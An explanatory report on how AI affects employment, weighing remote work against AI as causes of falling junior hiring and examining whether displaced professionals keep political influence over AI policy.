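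Total announced cuts fell by 41 percent, to 692,510. More than half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025, so the lower total is weak evidence that AI is doing little harm. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts, 16 percent more than a year earlier and the most of any industry.

In the summer of 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,250 US workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 percent said they had received a promotion related to AI (SmarterArticles, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026). Applied to a US workforce of roughly 160 million, 3 percent would be almost 5 million people, more than twenty times Challenger's count. But the survey estimate rests on about 40 respondents, who may not know why they lost their jobs. Challenger's count includes only cuts that employers announce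 and blame on AI, and neither figure includes people whom employers never hired.

### Freelancers and offshore workers

Online freelancers and offshore service workers come closest to doing purely remote work, and their clients can stop buying from them without dismissing anyone. US employment data also cover these workers least well. A freelance designer is not on her clients' payrolls. The household survey includes the self-employed, but it still counts a designer who has lost half of her clients as employed. *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) cites data from freelance markets as part of its evidence that pressure on entry-level professional work is growing.

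US employment data do not count offshore workers. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the jobs are lost in the Philippines and US employment stays the same. If the bank moves a call centre from Ohio to Manila, US data show job losses in an occupation highly exposed to AI, even though AI may have had nothing to do with them. Some of the fall in American customer service employment could therefore be ordinary offshoring. Call centres in India and the Philippines should grow if American work is moving there and shrink if AI is replacing it.

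In payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers also grew more slowly in AI-exposed occupations that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Employers could not easily have moved most of those jobs abroad, so offshoring is unlikely to explain the whole American decline.

### Whether established professionals are losing

Established professionals in exposed occupations have not, as a group, lost work so far. Dominski and colleagues found that the number of college graduates aged 30 to 49 in these occupations rose by about 4.5 percent for each standard deviation increase in exposure, and that more of them worked full-time. AI may not be the cause, because employment among graduates as a whole was already improving in the same occupations before ChatGPT.

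The people who have lost work differ from the typical worker in an exposed occupation. In the most exposed quarter of occupations, 63 percent of workers have a degree and average pay is about $46 an hour, compared with 11 percent and $21 in the least exposed quarter. But within the exposed occupations, the clearest losses have been among young people without degrees, many of whom would have worked in customer service or as clerks. So far, most of the losses have not fallen on the people on whom Blinder's political prediction depends.

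Pay has changed little. In the household survey, pay neither rose nor fell with exposure among workers with the same characteristics. In the payroll data, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs for experienced workers who stayed with the same employer. Base pay excludes bonuses and shares, which make up much of many highly paid professionals' earnings, so larger losses could have gone unnoticed.

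Some established professionals also appear to have lost their jobs even as others found work in the same occupations. The unemployment rate of graduates rose by 0.55 percentage points for each standard deviation of increased exposure, and by about as much among older graduates as among younger ones. The survey assigns unemployed people to their last occupation, so these graduates had already worked in exposed jobs. The same comparison showed no such increase before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment claims in California in which Hyman and colleagues also found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. Liu and Trefler's work on offshoring showed that displaced workers can fare badly even when average outcomes barely change. Three years of data are too few to tell whether these graduates will recover their earlier pay.

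## Remote work or AI as the cause of weak junior hiring

Some economists think that remote work, not AI, explains most of the decline in junior hiring, because the office occupations that have lost young workers since 2022 are largely the ones that went remote in 2020, and beginners are harder to train remotely. Their case is strongest for the years before 2025, when few firms used AI. It is weaker for 2026, because the decline has continued while AI has improved quickly and remote work has changed little.

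### How one cause can look like the other

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) compares a remote-work score with an AI score for 683 occupations. The remote-work score is the share of job postings from 2021 and 2022 that Hansen and colleagues classified as remote, and the AI score comes from *GPTs are GPTs*. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and accountants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

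If remote work reduces junior hiring, a study that measures only AI exposure will mistake part of that effect for an effect of AI. Economists call this omitted-variable bias:

measured AI effect = true AI effect + (true remote-work effect × slope)

The slope is how much an occupation's remote-work score tends to rise when its AI score rises by one unit.

In an example with invented numbers, remote work lowers the junior share of new hires by 2 percentage points for each unit of its score, AI has no effect, and the slope between the two scores is 0.7. A study that leaves out remote work will wrongly find an AI effect of 0 + (−2 × 0.7) = −1.4 points. Conversely, if AI lowered the junior share by 2 points per unit and remote work had no effect, a study that measured only remote work would wrongly find that remote work lowered the share by 1.4 points.

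The usual way to separate the effects of remote work and AI is to estimate them together, but this works well only if the scores for both are accurate. When one factor's score is much less accurate, some of that factor's effect tends to be attributed to the other.

### The evidence that remote work matters more

Lambert and Schindler analyzed 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They counted a hire as junior if the job title and the person's work history placed the position in the lowest two of seven seniority levels. About two-thirds of new hires were junior in 2019. By 2025, that share had fallen by 8 to 11 percentage points in each of the four countries.

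Taken separately, the remote-work and AI scores predict almost the same decline in junior hiring. Occupations with a high score on either measure lost about 5 points more of their junior share by 2025 than occupations with a score two standard deviations lower. The share of postings open to people with three years' experience or less also fell by about 3 points more. When Lambert and Schindler estimated both effects together, the remote-work effect on hires shrank by only about a sixth, while the AI effect shrank by more than two-thirds and was often indistinguishable from zero.

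The paper compares financial analysts, who can often work remotely, with construction carpenters, who can't. By 2025, the share of new hires who were senior rather than junior had risen by roughly five percentage points among financial analysts, relative to carpenters.

The result survived most of their checks. It held when they dropped any single group of occupations, and the remote-work effect was larger than the AI effect in 22 of 24 comparisons using other scores. In Britain, however, remote work had no clear effect on the experience that postings required, and in one analysis of hires the AI effect remained alongside the remote-work effect. This counts against the remote-work explanation, because the share of postings offering remote work has grown much more in Britain than in the United States.

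Lambert and Schindler also matched firms whose jobs were similarly exposed to remote work and AI, then compared those that had actually advertised any remote job in 2021 or 2022 with those that had not. In later years, the junior share of new hires fell by about one percentage point more at the firms that had advertised remote jobs. Lambert and Schindler could not run the same test for AI because nobody has data on AI adoption for so many firms.

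The remote-work score may also be the better measure. It records what employers offered, while the AI score is a judgment from early 2023 about what language models might do. Lambert and Schindler simulated random errors in the AI score and found that the errors would have to be as large as the real differences between occupations to produce a false remote-work effect in even 5 percent of trials. But the errors may not be random. When they used three AI scores to estimate the reliability of each, the estimates ranged from −11 to 5, whereas random errors would have produced estimates between 0 and 1. The simulation therefore doesn't rule out that a better AI score would show a larger effect.

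Timing is simpler evidence for their argument. The economist David Deming, in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, points out that the junior share was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out, and that only 5.4 percent of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024. AI can't explain the decline before ChatGPT. Deming also notes another possible cause besides remote work. Workers were quitting at record rates in 2022, which made employers less willing to train people who might soon leave.

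### How remote work could raise graduate unemployment

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and two universities reached a similar conclusion from unemployment data. They estimate that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24 (Emanuel 2026, *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*).

The researchers compared graduates aged 18 to 28 with older graduates, both in jobs that people can do remotely, such as software engineering, and in jobs that they can't, such as mechanical engineering. In the remote-capable jobs, unemployment rose by almost one percentage point among young graduates and fell slightly among older ones. In the other jobs, the gap between young and old widened in 2020 but soon closed again. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the pattern was similar for workers without degrees.

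Emanuel calls the 64 percent a back-of-the-envelope figure. It depends on how many young graduates are in remote-capable jobs, roughly as follows:

share explained = (share of young graduates in remote-capable jobs × extra rise in unemployment there) ÷ total rise

In an example with invented numbers, if half of young graduates were in these jobs and their unemployment rate rose by an extra 0.8 points, the overall rate would rise by an extra 0.4 points. If the overall rate had risen by 0.6 points in total, remote work would explain two-thirds of the rise.

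The calculation attributes the whole extra rise to remote work, although remote-capable jobs differ from other jobs in many ways. The economists checked one of these differences, AI exposure, and found that the gaps between younger and older workers remained when they held it constant. But their estimate ends in 2024, before AI agents came into wide use. Michigan Public's *Remote work -- not AI -- has sidelined recent college graduates, research finds* (2026) reported that Emma Harrington, one of the three economists, said the story could change over the next few years. The total rise in unemployment among young graduates is also small, from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–19 to 3.7 percent in 2022–25.

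### Why distance makes beginners less attractive

The remote-work explanation is that training junior staff costs more when people work apart. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a Fortune 500 company from 2019 to 2024. The company closed its offices in 2020 and later ordered staff back. Both changes affected teams that had sat together more than teams already spread across sites, so the economists could compare the two groups.

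Sitting near teammates increased the feedback engineers received on their code by 18.3 percent and improved the code's quality. Younger and newer engineers gained most. Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, so remote work increased their output but reduced training.

The company's hiring fits this explanation. It hired fewer inexperienced engineers while its offices were closed and went back to hiring them after the offices reopened. It kept choosing experienced people for teams spread across sites.

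One reader of Emanuel's post objected that orders to return to the office drive senior staff to quit, which would create openings for juniors even if training did not change. Another said that software engineering, with its formal code reviews, may not be typical of consulting or finance. One of the economists replied to the first point that senior resignations should have lowered employment among older workers, but it did not fall in the data. The second objection is harder to answer because the detailed evidence comes from a single company.

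Lambert and Schindler put the same mechanism into a model of hiring. In simplified form:

value of a junior hire = output − senior time spent supervising − wage + (chance of becoming senior × value of a senior worker)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a junior analyst produces work worth $70,000 a year, takes up $15,000 of senior colleagues' time and earns $60,000. The firm loses $5,000 on her this year. It hires her anyway because she has a 20 percent chance of becoming a senior analyst worth $100,000. That chance is worth $20,000, so the hire is worth $15,000 overall.

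- If she works remotely, supervision might cost $20,000 and her chance of becoming senior might fall to 10 percent. The hire is then worth nothing.
- If she works in the office but AI can do some of her tasks cheaply, her output might be worth only $55,000. The hire is again worth nothing.

Either change could stop the firm from hiring her, and anyone who saw only the hiring records couldn't tell which one had.

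The model also predicts that remote work will widen the gap between senior and junior starting pay. Lambert and Schindler found that the gap did widen in more remote occupations, but not in occupations more exposed to AI.

### Tests in which an AI effect remains

In the payroll data, controlling for remote work hardly changes the result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an 18-point gap in young workers' employment between the most and least AI-exposed occupations. The gap shrank to 15.2 points when they controlled for the remote-work score that Lambert and Schindler used, and to 17.3 points when they controlled for Dingel and Neiman's classification.

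Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis as closely as they could on the payroll data and got the opposite result. The table shows the percentage-point change in the junior share of new hires for each standard deviation of exposure.

| | AI alone | AI, with remote work included | Remote work alone | Remote work, with AI included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler, average for 2023–25 | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.69 | −1.42 |
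| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2025 | −1.06 | −1.52 | −0.32 | +0.59 |

The two studies use nearly the same method, so the data must account for most of the difference in their results. The payroll data cover only the United States and include few very small firms, while online profiles leave out people who don't post one. The studies also define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler used the role's seniority, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the worker's age. A 35-year-old who retrains and takes an entry-level job is junior by the first definition but not by the second.

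When the payroll analysis includes both causes, its AI estimate for 2018 is already −0.59 relative to 2019, before either generative AI or mass remote work. Estimates that move this much in a normal year are weak evidence for what caused a change of 1.52 points. The payroll result also implies that remote work slightly increased junior hiring, which is hard to reconcile with the evidence on training.

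Dominski and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation with the US household survey, which has included a question about working from home since October 2022. The table shows how each control changes their estimate for young workers, per standard deviation of AI exposure.

| What they held constant | Estimated fall in workers under 30 |
|---|---|
| No remote-work measure | 8.2% |
| Change in the share working remotely, 2023–26 | 7.6% |
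| Share working remotely at the start | 5.7% |
| Both the starting share and its change | 4.7% |
| Hours worked remotely instead of the share | 4.4% |

At least half of the decline remains in every version, but the last two estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero at the 5 percent level.

The 7.6 percent figure is a weak test, although it looks like the best evidence for AI. Remote work surged in 2020 and 2021, so the change after 2023 misses most of the increase that Lambert and Schindler think weakened junior hiring. Controlling for the starting share is a fairer test, and it removes about a third of the decline. But Dominski and colleagues warn that AI may itself change how many people work remotely, in which case controlling for remote work would remove some of AI's effect.

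Remote work alone also makes it hard to explain the link in the payroll data between young workers' employment losses and handing tasks over to AI. Holding other kinds of AI use constant, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of the youngest workers fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation of this use, and that the effect shrank with age. Costlier training under remote work would explain the age pattern, but not why the losses depend on how people use AI.

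The gap also kept widening in both the payroll data and the household survey until mid-2026. Remote work could still be responsible if employers took years to change their hiring, but a delayed reaction should have faded rather than grown. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so they can't show whether remote work still predicts the decline better than AI exposure does.

According to *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (November 2026), it is still unresolved how far AI reduces demand for juniors, and why. The studies are consistent with remote work causing more of the early decline and AI causing more of the later one, but no study has tested that sequence directly.

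### Remote work as a step towards AI

In Forked Lightning, Deming argues that remote work came first and made AI more useful, so the two should not be treated as rival explanations for weak junior hiring. A junior office job used to combine routine tasks, such as building spreadsheets, with an apprenticeship. When offices closed, the apprenticeship suffered, and firms had to move the routine tasks into customer service tickets, shared documents and chat threads. Software can read all of these, unlike a conversation across a desk. Deming compares the change to the introduction of the shipping container, which put cargo into standard boxes that ports could handle by machine.

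Remote work also let employers search farther away for experienced staff. In 2019 less than 4 percent of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace, and more than 12 percent of new hires now do. A firm that can recruit a trained analyst from another state has less reason to train one.

The evidence that remote work leads to AI adoption comes mainly from Schubert, who studied US job postings. Firms that offer remote work may be more technologically advanced, so he used only the differences in remote hiring that came from pressure by rival employers. When this pressure raised a firm's share of remote postings by 10 percentage points in 2021–22, the share of its postings that mentioned generative AI in 2023–24 was 0.4 points higher. The difference was 0.7 points between occupations in the same firm.

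These effects are modest, and an earlier version of Schubert's paper put them at 0.6 and 2.2 points, so they depend a good deal on the method. Postings also record only the AI skills that employers ask for, not how much their staff use AI. Still, the direction of the effects supports Deming, as does the fact that remote work led firms to hire more people with technical skills and that firms with those skills later adopted AI faster.

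The response was larger at firms that had ordered staff back to the office. Schubert takes these orders as a sign that remote work had gone badly, and suggests that the firms turned to AI to avoid the problems of managing people remotely. AI may also reduce remote work. An earlier version of Schubert's paper found that after ChatGPT's release, the firms most exposed to AI cut the remote share of their hiring by about 19 percent relative to similar firms.

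This makes it harder to interpret Lambert and Schindler's result. A firm might have gone remote in 2021, adopted AI in 2023 because its work was already digital, and then stopped hiring juniors because AI did their tasks. Their method would attribute the lost jobs to remote work, since it measures which firms went remote but not which adopted AI. That would be correct in the sense that remote work started the process, but bringing everyone back to the office would not restore the jobs.

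### What would settle the question, and why it matters

The most useful data would record how much each firm's staff work remotely, how much they use AI and whom the firm hires. Economists could then compare office-based firms that use AI with remote firms that don't. The Danish records that link firms' AI use to their payrolls already cover AI use and hiring, but not remote work. Because firms choose whether to adopt AI or remote work, researchers would also need to find firms that adopted one of them for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

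Occupations with only one kind of exposure can help separate the effects of remote work and AI. Lawyers and therapists can often work remotely but have relatively low AI exposure, while bank tellers and file clerks have relatively high AI exposure but often can't work remotely. So far these comparisons conflict. Deming notes that in Lambert and Schindler's data, junior hiring fell more in remote-capable jobs with low AI exposure, but the payroll data also show losses among young workers in AI-exposed jobs that can't be done remotely.

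If remote work is the cause, firms that return to the office should start hiring juniors again, as the Fortune 500 company did. Junior hiring at these firms should stay low if AI is the cause. Schubert's results complicate this test, because the firms that ordered people back were also the ones whose AI adoption responded most to remote work.

The two causes call for different policies. Lambert and Schindler find their result encouraging because employers can fix much of the problem themselves. They cite experiments in which training new staff in person, or bringing remote workers in for just one day a month, improved later performance. If AI is the main cause, better management won't be enough, and they suggest that governments may need to subsidise junior wages or change how they tax employers. Subsidies would waste a lot of public money if the real problem was training, which firms could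 have solved by changing their office schedules, but relying on those changes when the real problem was AI would leave a generation of graduates without a way into their professions.

The cause also matters for established professionals. If it is remote work, they have little to fear, since employers are choosing them over beginners. If it is AI, their safety depends on AI remaining worse at senior work than at junior work. Deming doubts that it will, and expects more senior workers to come under pressure as AI improves.

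## Arguments about the political leverage of displaced professionals

If AI displaces established professionals, the political effect will depend on how much influence they keep after losing work. The optimistic case is that they vote and donate more than other people and that governments pay them more attention, while the pessimistic case is that most of this influence comes from having the job.

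### Votes, money and skills

Well-paid and educated Americans participate more in politics than other Americans. Around 1990, the political scientists Kay Schlozman, Sidney Verba and Henry Brady surveyed more than 15,000 people and interviewed 2,517 of them at length. They reported in The American Prospect after the 1996 election that people in the bottom fifth by family income were about three-fifths as likely to vote as people in the top tenth, half as likely to contact an official and one-tenth as likely to donate to a campaign. The 3 percent with family incomes over $125,000 cast 4 percent of the votes and gave 35 percent of the campaign money.

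This premise is well supported for people who still have their incomes. The effects of losing a job are easier to judge if the resources for political participation are considered separately. *Beyond SES*, by Brady, Verba and Schlozman, lists three: time, money and civic skills, meaning the ability to communicate and organise, which people develop partly at work.

A laid-off accountant still knows how to write to a legislator and run a meeting. She also has more free time, which depends on whether a person has a job or young children, not on income. But she has less money, which is distributed more unequally than time or skills. Among campaign volunteers in the survey, the poorest group gave four hours a week more than the richest, but among donors the richest gave nearly 14 times as much money as the poorest. A graduate who never gets a professional job is in a weaker position than the accountant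 because she has neither savings nor years of practice using these skills.

A later Scholars Strategy Network summary of the same research programme (2013) reports that the advantages of affluent and educated Americans persist over time and across generations, especially in organised politics. This finding describes the group as a whole and doesn't show that individuals stay as active after their careers collapse.

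### Whose preferences become law

Political participation brings influence only if governments respond to it. In *Inequality and Democratic Responsiveness*, Gilens matched more than 2,000 survey questions about proposed US policies, asked between 1964 and 2006, with what the federal government then did. When affluent people (at the 90th percentile of household income) disagreed with poorer people, policy tended to follow the affluent and had almost no relationship with what poor or middle-income people wanted. Even people at the 70th percentile had little influence. Gilens considers donations the best explanation, because donating is the only kind of participation in which the affluent differ as much from the middle class as from the poor.

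If Gilens is right, a professional household could lose most of its political influence when one member loses a job. Average pay in the occupations most exposed to AI is about $46 an hour, or roughly $96,000 a year for full-time work. A couple who both earn that much are near the 90th percentile of income, which was about $155,000 in 2022. If one of them loses work, they fall far below it.

But Gilens's result may be partly a statistical artefact, according to Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Rich and poor Americans usually want similar things, so Gilens looked separately at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. An example with invented numbers shows how that can mislead:

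| Policy | Support among the rich | Support among the poor | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| D | 60% | 80% | 30% |

In a hypothetical set of four policies, the rich like A and B more than the poor do, and the poor like C and D more than the rich do. Within each pair, a policy with 40 points more support from either group has a 20-point higher chance of becoming law. But a line fitted through all four policies is flat for the poor and steep for the rich, as if only the rich mattered. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Enns finds it in Gilens's data and concludes that the data don't show governments ignoring most voters.

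The rich still seem to do better in this example. Policy A, with support from 40 percent of the rich and 20 percent of the poor, has a 50 percent chance of passing, while policy C, with support from 20 percent of the rich and 40 percent of the poor, has a 10 percent chance. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) put a similar objection to Enns on his blog. Enns replied that this may not be an advantage, because if most affluent people oppose a policy, they gain nothing when it passes, even if the poor oppose it more.

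The political scientist Mads Elkjær reviews 25 studies in WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* Most find that governments respond more to people with higher incomes, in Europe as much as in the United States. The estimated size of the difference depends mainly on the statistical model. Elkjær suggests that affluent people may follow the news more closely and adjust their views to events, which would make governments look more responsive to them than they are.

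Governments probably respond to professionals at least as much as to the average voter, but the evidence that they respond much more is weak. All of this research sorts people by current income, so it can't show whether former high earners keep any extra influence.

### Skilled voters and public platforms

Professionals might also matter to governments because the economy depends on their skills. In *Democracy and Prosperity*, Iversen and Soskice (2022) argue that advanced industries depend on national workforces that companies can't easily replace abroad. Skilled voters support parties that manage the economy well, and governments invest in education and technology in return. The voters who decide elections see themselves as net contributors to the welfare state.

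Critics doubt that voters reason this way. A review in Econlib calls the argument "a bit of a 'just-so' story" and says that real voting behaviour is much less sophisticated. But even if Iversen and Soskice are right, and governments look after skilled voters because industry needs their skills, governments would lose that reason to look after professionals whom AI displaces. A displaced accountant would still have a vote, but she might want higher benefits while her former colleagues want lower taxes.

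Some commentators expect professionals to be heard because they work in or near the media. An essay in UnHerd (2026) points out that the people at risk include journalists, lawyers and policy staff, who "produce political legitimacy itself". GZERO Media's *How AI will roil politics even if it creates more jobs* imagines a movement like Occupy Wall Street led by people who work on Wall Street. Neither offers data. So far, customer service representatives have lost far more work than journalists have.

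Professional bodies provide more political leverage in fields where the law gives them a role, such as medicine and law. Programmers and financial analysts mostly have no equivalent. Professional bodies also depend on dues, which come mostly from members who have jobs.

### What goes with the job

Workers have leverage over employers when they can stop work that nobody else can do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that unions lose this leverage once employers can use AI instead of their members. Professionals could therefore lose bargaining power while they still have jobs. The British think tank IPPR wants governments to rebuild worker power now for a similar reason.

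People often join campaigns because someone they know asks them, and many professionals meet those people at work. Someone who worked alone at home may have had few such ties even before losing the job.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from employers to the state:

1. States need their citizens' labour, taxes and military service. This need has pushed rulers to educate people and give them political rights.
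2. If AI does most of the work, governments will raise more of their money from AI profits and less from wages.
3. Ignoring citizens then costs a government less, even if elections continue.

Their main evidence for the third step is the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and depends less on its people. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 position paper, concludes that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so.

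The comparison with oil states supports only part of the argument. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, argues that resource money does the most political damage where institutions did not limit leaders' power before the money arrived. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Displaced professionals in countries with strong courts and competitive elections may therefore keep more influence than the comparison suggests. Rentier states also often spend generously to keep people loyal, so a government funded by AI could pay displaced professionals well and still give them little say.

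Retired people are a good counterexample in a democracy. Most no longer work, yet in the survey by Schlozman, Verba and Brady, 24 percent of Social Security recipients belonged to an organisation concerned with the programme, compared with 2 percent of welfare recipients. In the 1996 campaign, politicians seemed to expect an outcry if they threatened older people's interests, but they ignored welfare recipients without fear of one. Votes and organisation can apparently make up for economic dependence on the state. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that taxes on other people's work pay for those pensions.

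The fiscal argument applies to a much more automated economy than today's. Labour has received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century. If a few professions lost jobs, the government would still depend on workers, though it might no longer depend on those professions.

### Exit and voice

Hirschman's distinction between leaving (exit) and complaining or organising (voice) helps explain why mobility can either increase or reduce professionals' influence. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, modelled this as a game between a citizen and a government that has taken something worth 1 from her. She can accept the loss and get 0, protest at a cost of c, or exit to an alternative worth E. Exit includes moving money, changing career and voting for another party. The government values her continued support at L.

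Protest works only if E > 0 and L > 1. The citizen must have somewhere better to go, and the government must value her support more than what it took. She will bother to protest only if what she would win, 1 − c, is at least as good as leaving. With a protest cost of 0.2, the model gives these outcomes for a software engineer:

| Her situation | E | L | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good alternatives, and the government needs her | 0.5 | 1.5 | She protests and the government gives way |
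| An excellent offer elsewhere | 0.9 | 1.5 | She leaves, although protest would have worked |
| AI has cut demand for her skills everywhere | 0 | 1.5 | She accepts the loss |
| The government no longer needs her | 0.5 | 0.8 | She leaves and the government lets her |

Clark and colleagues note that skilled workers usually have better exit options because they can change careers more easily. Unlike a local recession, AI threatens that advantage. An editor gains little by moving from London to Toronto if publishers in both cities use the same software. But she can still vote for another party, so the collapse of her job market doesn't by itself leave her powerless.

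The model fits displacement by AI imperfectly because employers, not governments, decide most layoffs. It applies best to things a government controls, such as unemployment benefits or rules on how firms may use AI.

Exit can also weaken the people who stay. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, warned that voice suffers most when an organisation's most valuable members leave. If the best-connected analysts quickly find other work, those with fewer contacts and less money must make the case for help.

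Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that people can have power even when they cannot leave, because they have the strongest reason to organise and their protests tell a government things it didn't know. Schoppa expects the least pressure for reform when people can leave but lose something by doing so. Many displaced professionals may be in that position. An accountant who takes a lower-paid bookkeeping job has a real grievance but may not think it worth organising over.

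Offshore workers have the least leverage over AI policy. Call centres account for as much as 7 percent of GDP in the Philippines, according to GZERO Media, but their workers can't vote in the United States, where many of their clients and the largest AI companies are based. The workers can vote in the Philippines, whose government can support people who lose work but has little power over an American bank that replaces a call centre with software.

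### Why losses may not produce a movement

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson explained why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. If a campaign wins better unemployment benefits, everyone eligible receives them, including people who didn't take part. Each person is therefore tempted to let others campaign.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 displaced professionals would each gain $5,000 from a new law, and that a $100 donation from any one of them raises the law's chance of passing by one in 100,000. The donation returns five cents to the donor on average, so nobody gains by giving alone, even though the campaign would have $10 million if everyone gave. Clark and colleagues leave this problem out of their model by assuming that the group has already solved it.

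Organisations can overcome free-riding by offering benefits only to members, such as insurance or professional training, but they first have to find people to recruit. Workers who lose their jobs on the same day when a factory closes know who else was affected, but when an accounting firm hires four graduates instead of ten, nobody can say which six would have got the other jobs. Each rejected applicant may think she interviewed badly. This is a serious obstacle because most of the measured decline in employment among young workers has come from reduced hiring.

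Experienced professionals are best placed to speak for the junior recruits who are no longer hired, but they may also benefit from the recruits' absence. An experienced accountant who gives routine work to AI can serve more clients, and employment of graduates aged 30 to 49 has risen in occupations exposed to AI. A professional body with many such members will find it hard to campaign for limits on AI. By contrast, a few large AI companies each have enough at stake to pay for their own lobbying, and Olson expected groups to organise most easily under these conditions.

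These obstacles are not permanent. Social media helps strangers discover that they share a problem, and large layoffs would create groups of people who lost jobs at the same employer at the same time. Experienced professionals might also change sides if AI began to do their own work.

### Which party has a reason to act

Displaced professionals need a party that would gain by helping them. In *AI & Jobs*, written soon after the White House published its AI Action Plan in 2025, AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the American workers most exposed to AI tend to be young and urban, and therefore Democratic. In his view, Democrats would face pressure to act, while Republicans could treat the losses as other people's problem.

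Republicans also have reasons to avoid attacking AI. They hold the presidency while AI spreads, and technology executives and donors are part of their coalition. Leicht thinks they may prefer to present AI as a trade in which the country loses office jobs but gains blue-collar work building data centres.

In Clark and colleagues' terms, a government may depend on one group of citizens but not another. A Republican government doesn't depend on young urban professionals who would never vote for it. Democrats do depend on them, but can take them for granted if they would neither vote Republican nor stay at home. The professionals with the most leverage would be those whose votes both parties think they could win or lose. Angelo (2026) suggests in *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt* that such voters live in a "Wired Belt" of white-collar suburbs.

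Leicht's profile of the losers is uncertain, however, because the young people without degrees who have lost the most so far may be less reliably Democratic than young graduates. He also expects anxiety about job loss to matter more than actual losses, and that anxiety could spread well beyond the cities. The UnHerd essay predicts that voters will blame whichever party is in power, which would give Republicans a reason to respond even if most of the displaced vote against them.

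### Four conditions to test

Neither case can be settled by theory. If displaced professionals are to shape AI policy through democratic politics, four conditions should hold, and each can fail even if the others are met:

1. **A shared demand.** They have to blame AI and want much the same response from the government. If some want higher benefits and others want limits on AI, politicians can play one group off against the other.
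2. **Mobilisation.** They have to vote, donate or organise after losing work, or after coming to fear that they will. Lower turnout among displaced professionals would count against the optimistic case, however active they were before.
3. **Electoral weight.** Enough of them have to live where their votes could change the result, and be willing to change how they vote. Gilens found that policy follows public opinion more closely when a presidential election is near or Congress is evenly divided, so the same number of voters may count for more at some times than at others.
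4. **Conversion into law.** Governments have to adopt measures that help them or restrict the use of AI in their work. A law passed for other reasons, such as child safety or competition with China, would be weak evidence of their influence even if some professionals supported it.

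## What threatened professionals want: surveys and experiments

Surveys and experiments suggest that people whose jobs AI threatens do not yet agree on what they want from the government. Some fear for their jobs and want compensation or limits on the technology, while many others in exposed occupations expect AI to raise their pay. Most respondents still had jobs, so the results describe how people react to the threat of losing a job rather than to losing one.

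### How offshoring affected opinions about trade

Offshoring is a useful precedent because it also threatened some office workers and helped others. In *Occupation and the Political Economy of Trade*, Owen and Johnston (2017) argued that people in offshorable jobs can lose or gain from trade, depending on how routine their work is. Like Levy and Murnane, they expected routine work to face the most competition from abroad. Rich countries have an advantage in non-routine work, and people who do it may gain foreign customers. A computer programmer should therefore want more protection from trade than a systems designer, whose work can also move abroad but is less routine.

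Owen and Johnston tested this with surveys of about 41,000 people in rich democracies, conducted in 2003 and 2013. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that their country should limit imports to protect its economy. Owen and Johnston classified occupations as offshorable or not with Blinder's index, and gave each a routineness score from about −2.1 to 2.5, with an average of zero. After they controlled for education, nationalism and other differences, the 2003 data implied:

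effect of an offshorable job on support for import limits = −0.118 + 0.201 × routineness

In the least routine occupations, having an offshorable job lowered support for import limits by 0.54 points. In the most routine occupations, it raised support by 0.38 points. For comparison, four more years of schooling lowered support by 0.22 points. The estimated effect of offshorability is zero at a routineness score of about 0.6, well above the average score. Bookkeeping scores 0.43, so by this estimate offshorability did not make even bookkeepers more protectionist. The pattern in 2013 was similar.

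The statement mentioned "foreign products", so some respondents may have been thinking of goods such as cars rather than services such as accounting. But Owen and Johnston found much the same pattern when people were asked whether large international businesses damage local ones. Professionals with offshorable, non-routine jobs were more open to trade than people whose equally non-routine jobs could not be moved abroad. At least up to 2013, this counts against Blinder's expectation that offshoring would turn educated workers against open trade.

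Kaihovaara and Im (2020), in *Jobs at risk?*, found a similar division over immigration. They used surveys from 16 West European countries between 2002 and 2014, in which people rated from 0 to 10 how good immigration was for the economy. In offshorable occupations, workers with the most routine jobs gave ratings 1.7 points lower than those with the least routine jobs. In other occupations the gap was 0.8 points. People with offshorable, non-routine jobs were again the most favourable. Among routine workers, those whose jobs could move abroad were no more hostile to immigration than the rest.

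People with routine jobs also face competition from computers and foreign suppliers, so it isn't obvious why they should object to immigration in particular. One explanation Kaihovaara and Im discuss is that people often can't tell why their prospects have worsened, and may blame immigration because they think a government can limit it, whereas technology seems beyond anyone's control. Professionals who lose work to AI could misplace the blame in the same way. The study can't show whether they would, because it includes only people who had done paid work in the previous week.

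### Who feels threatened by AI

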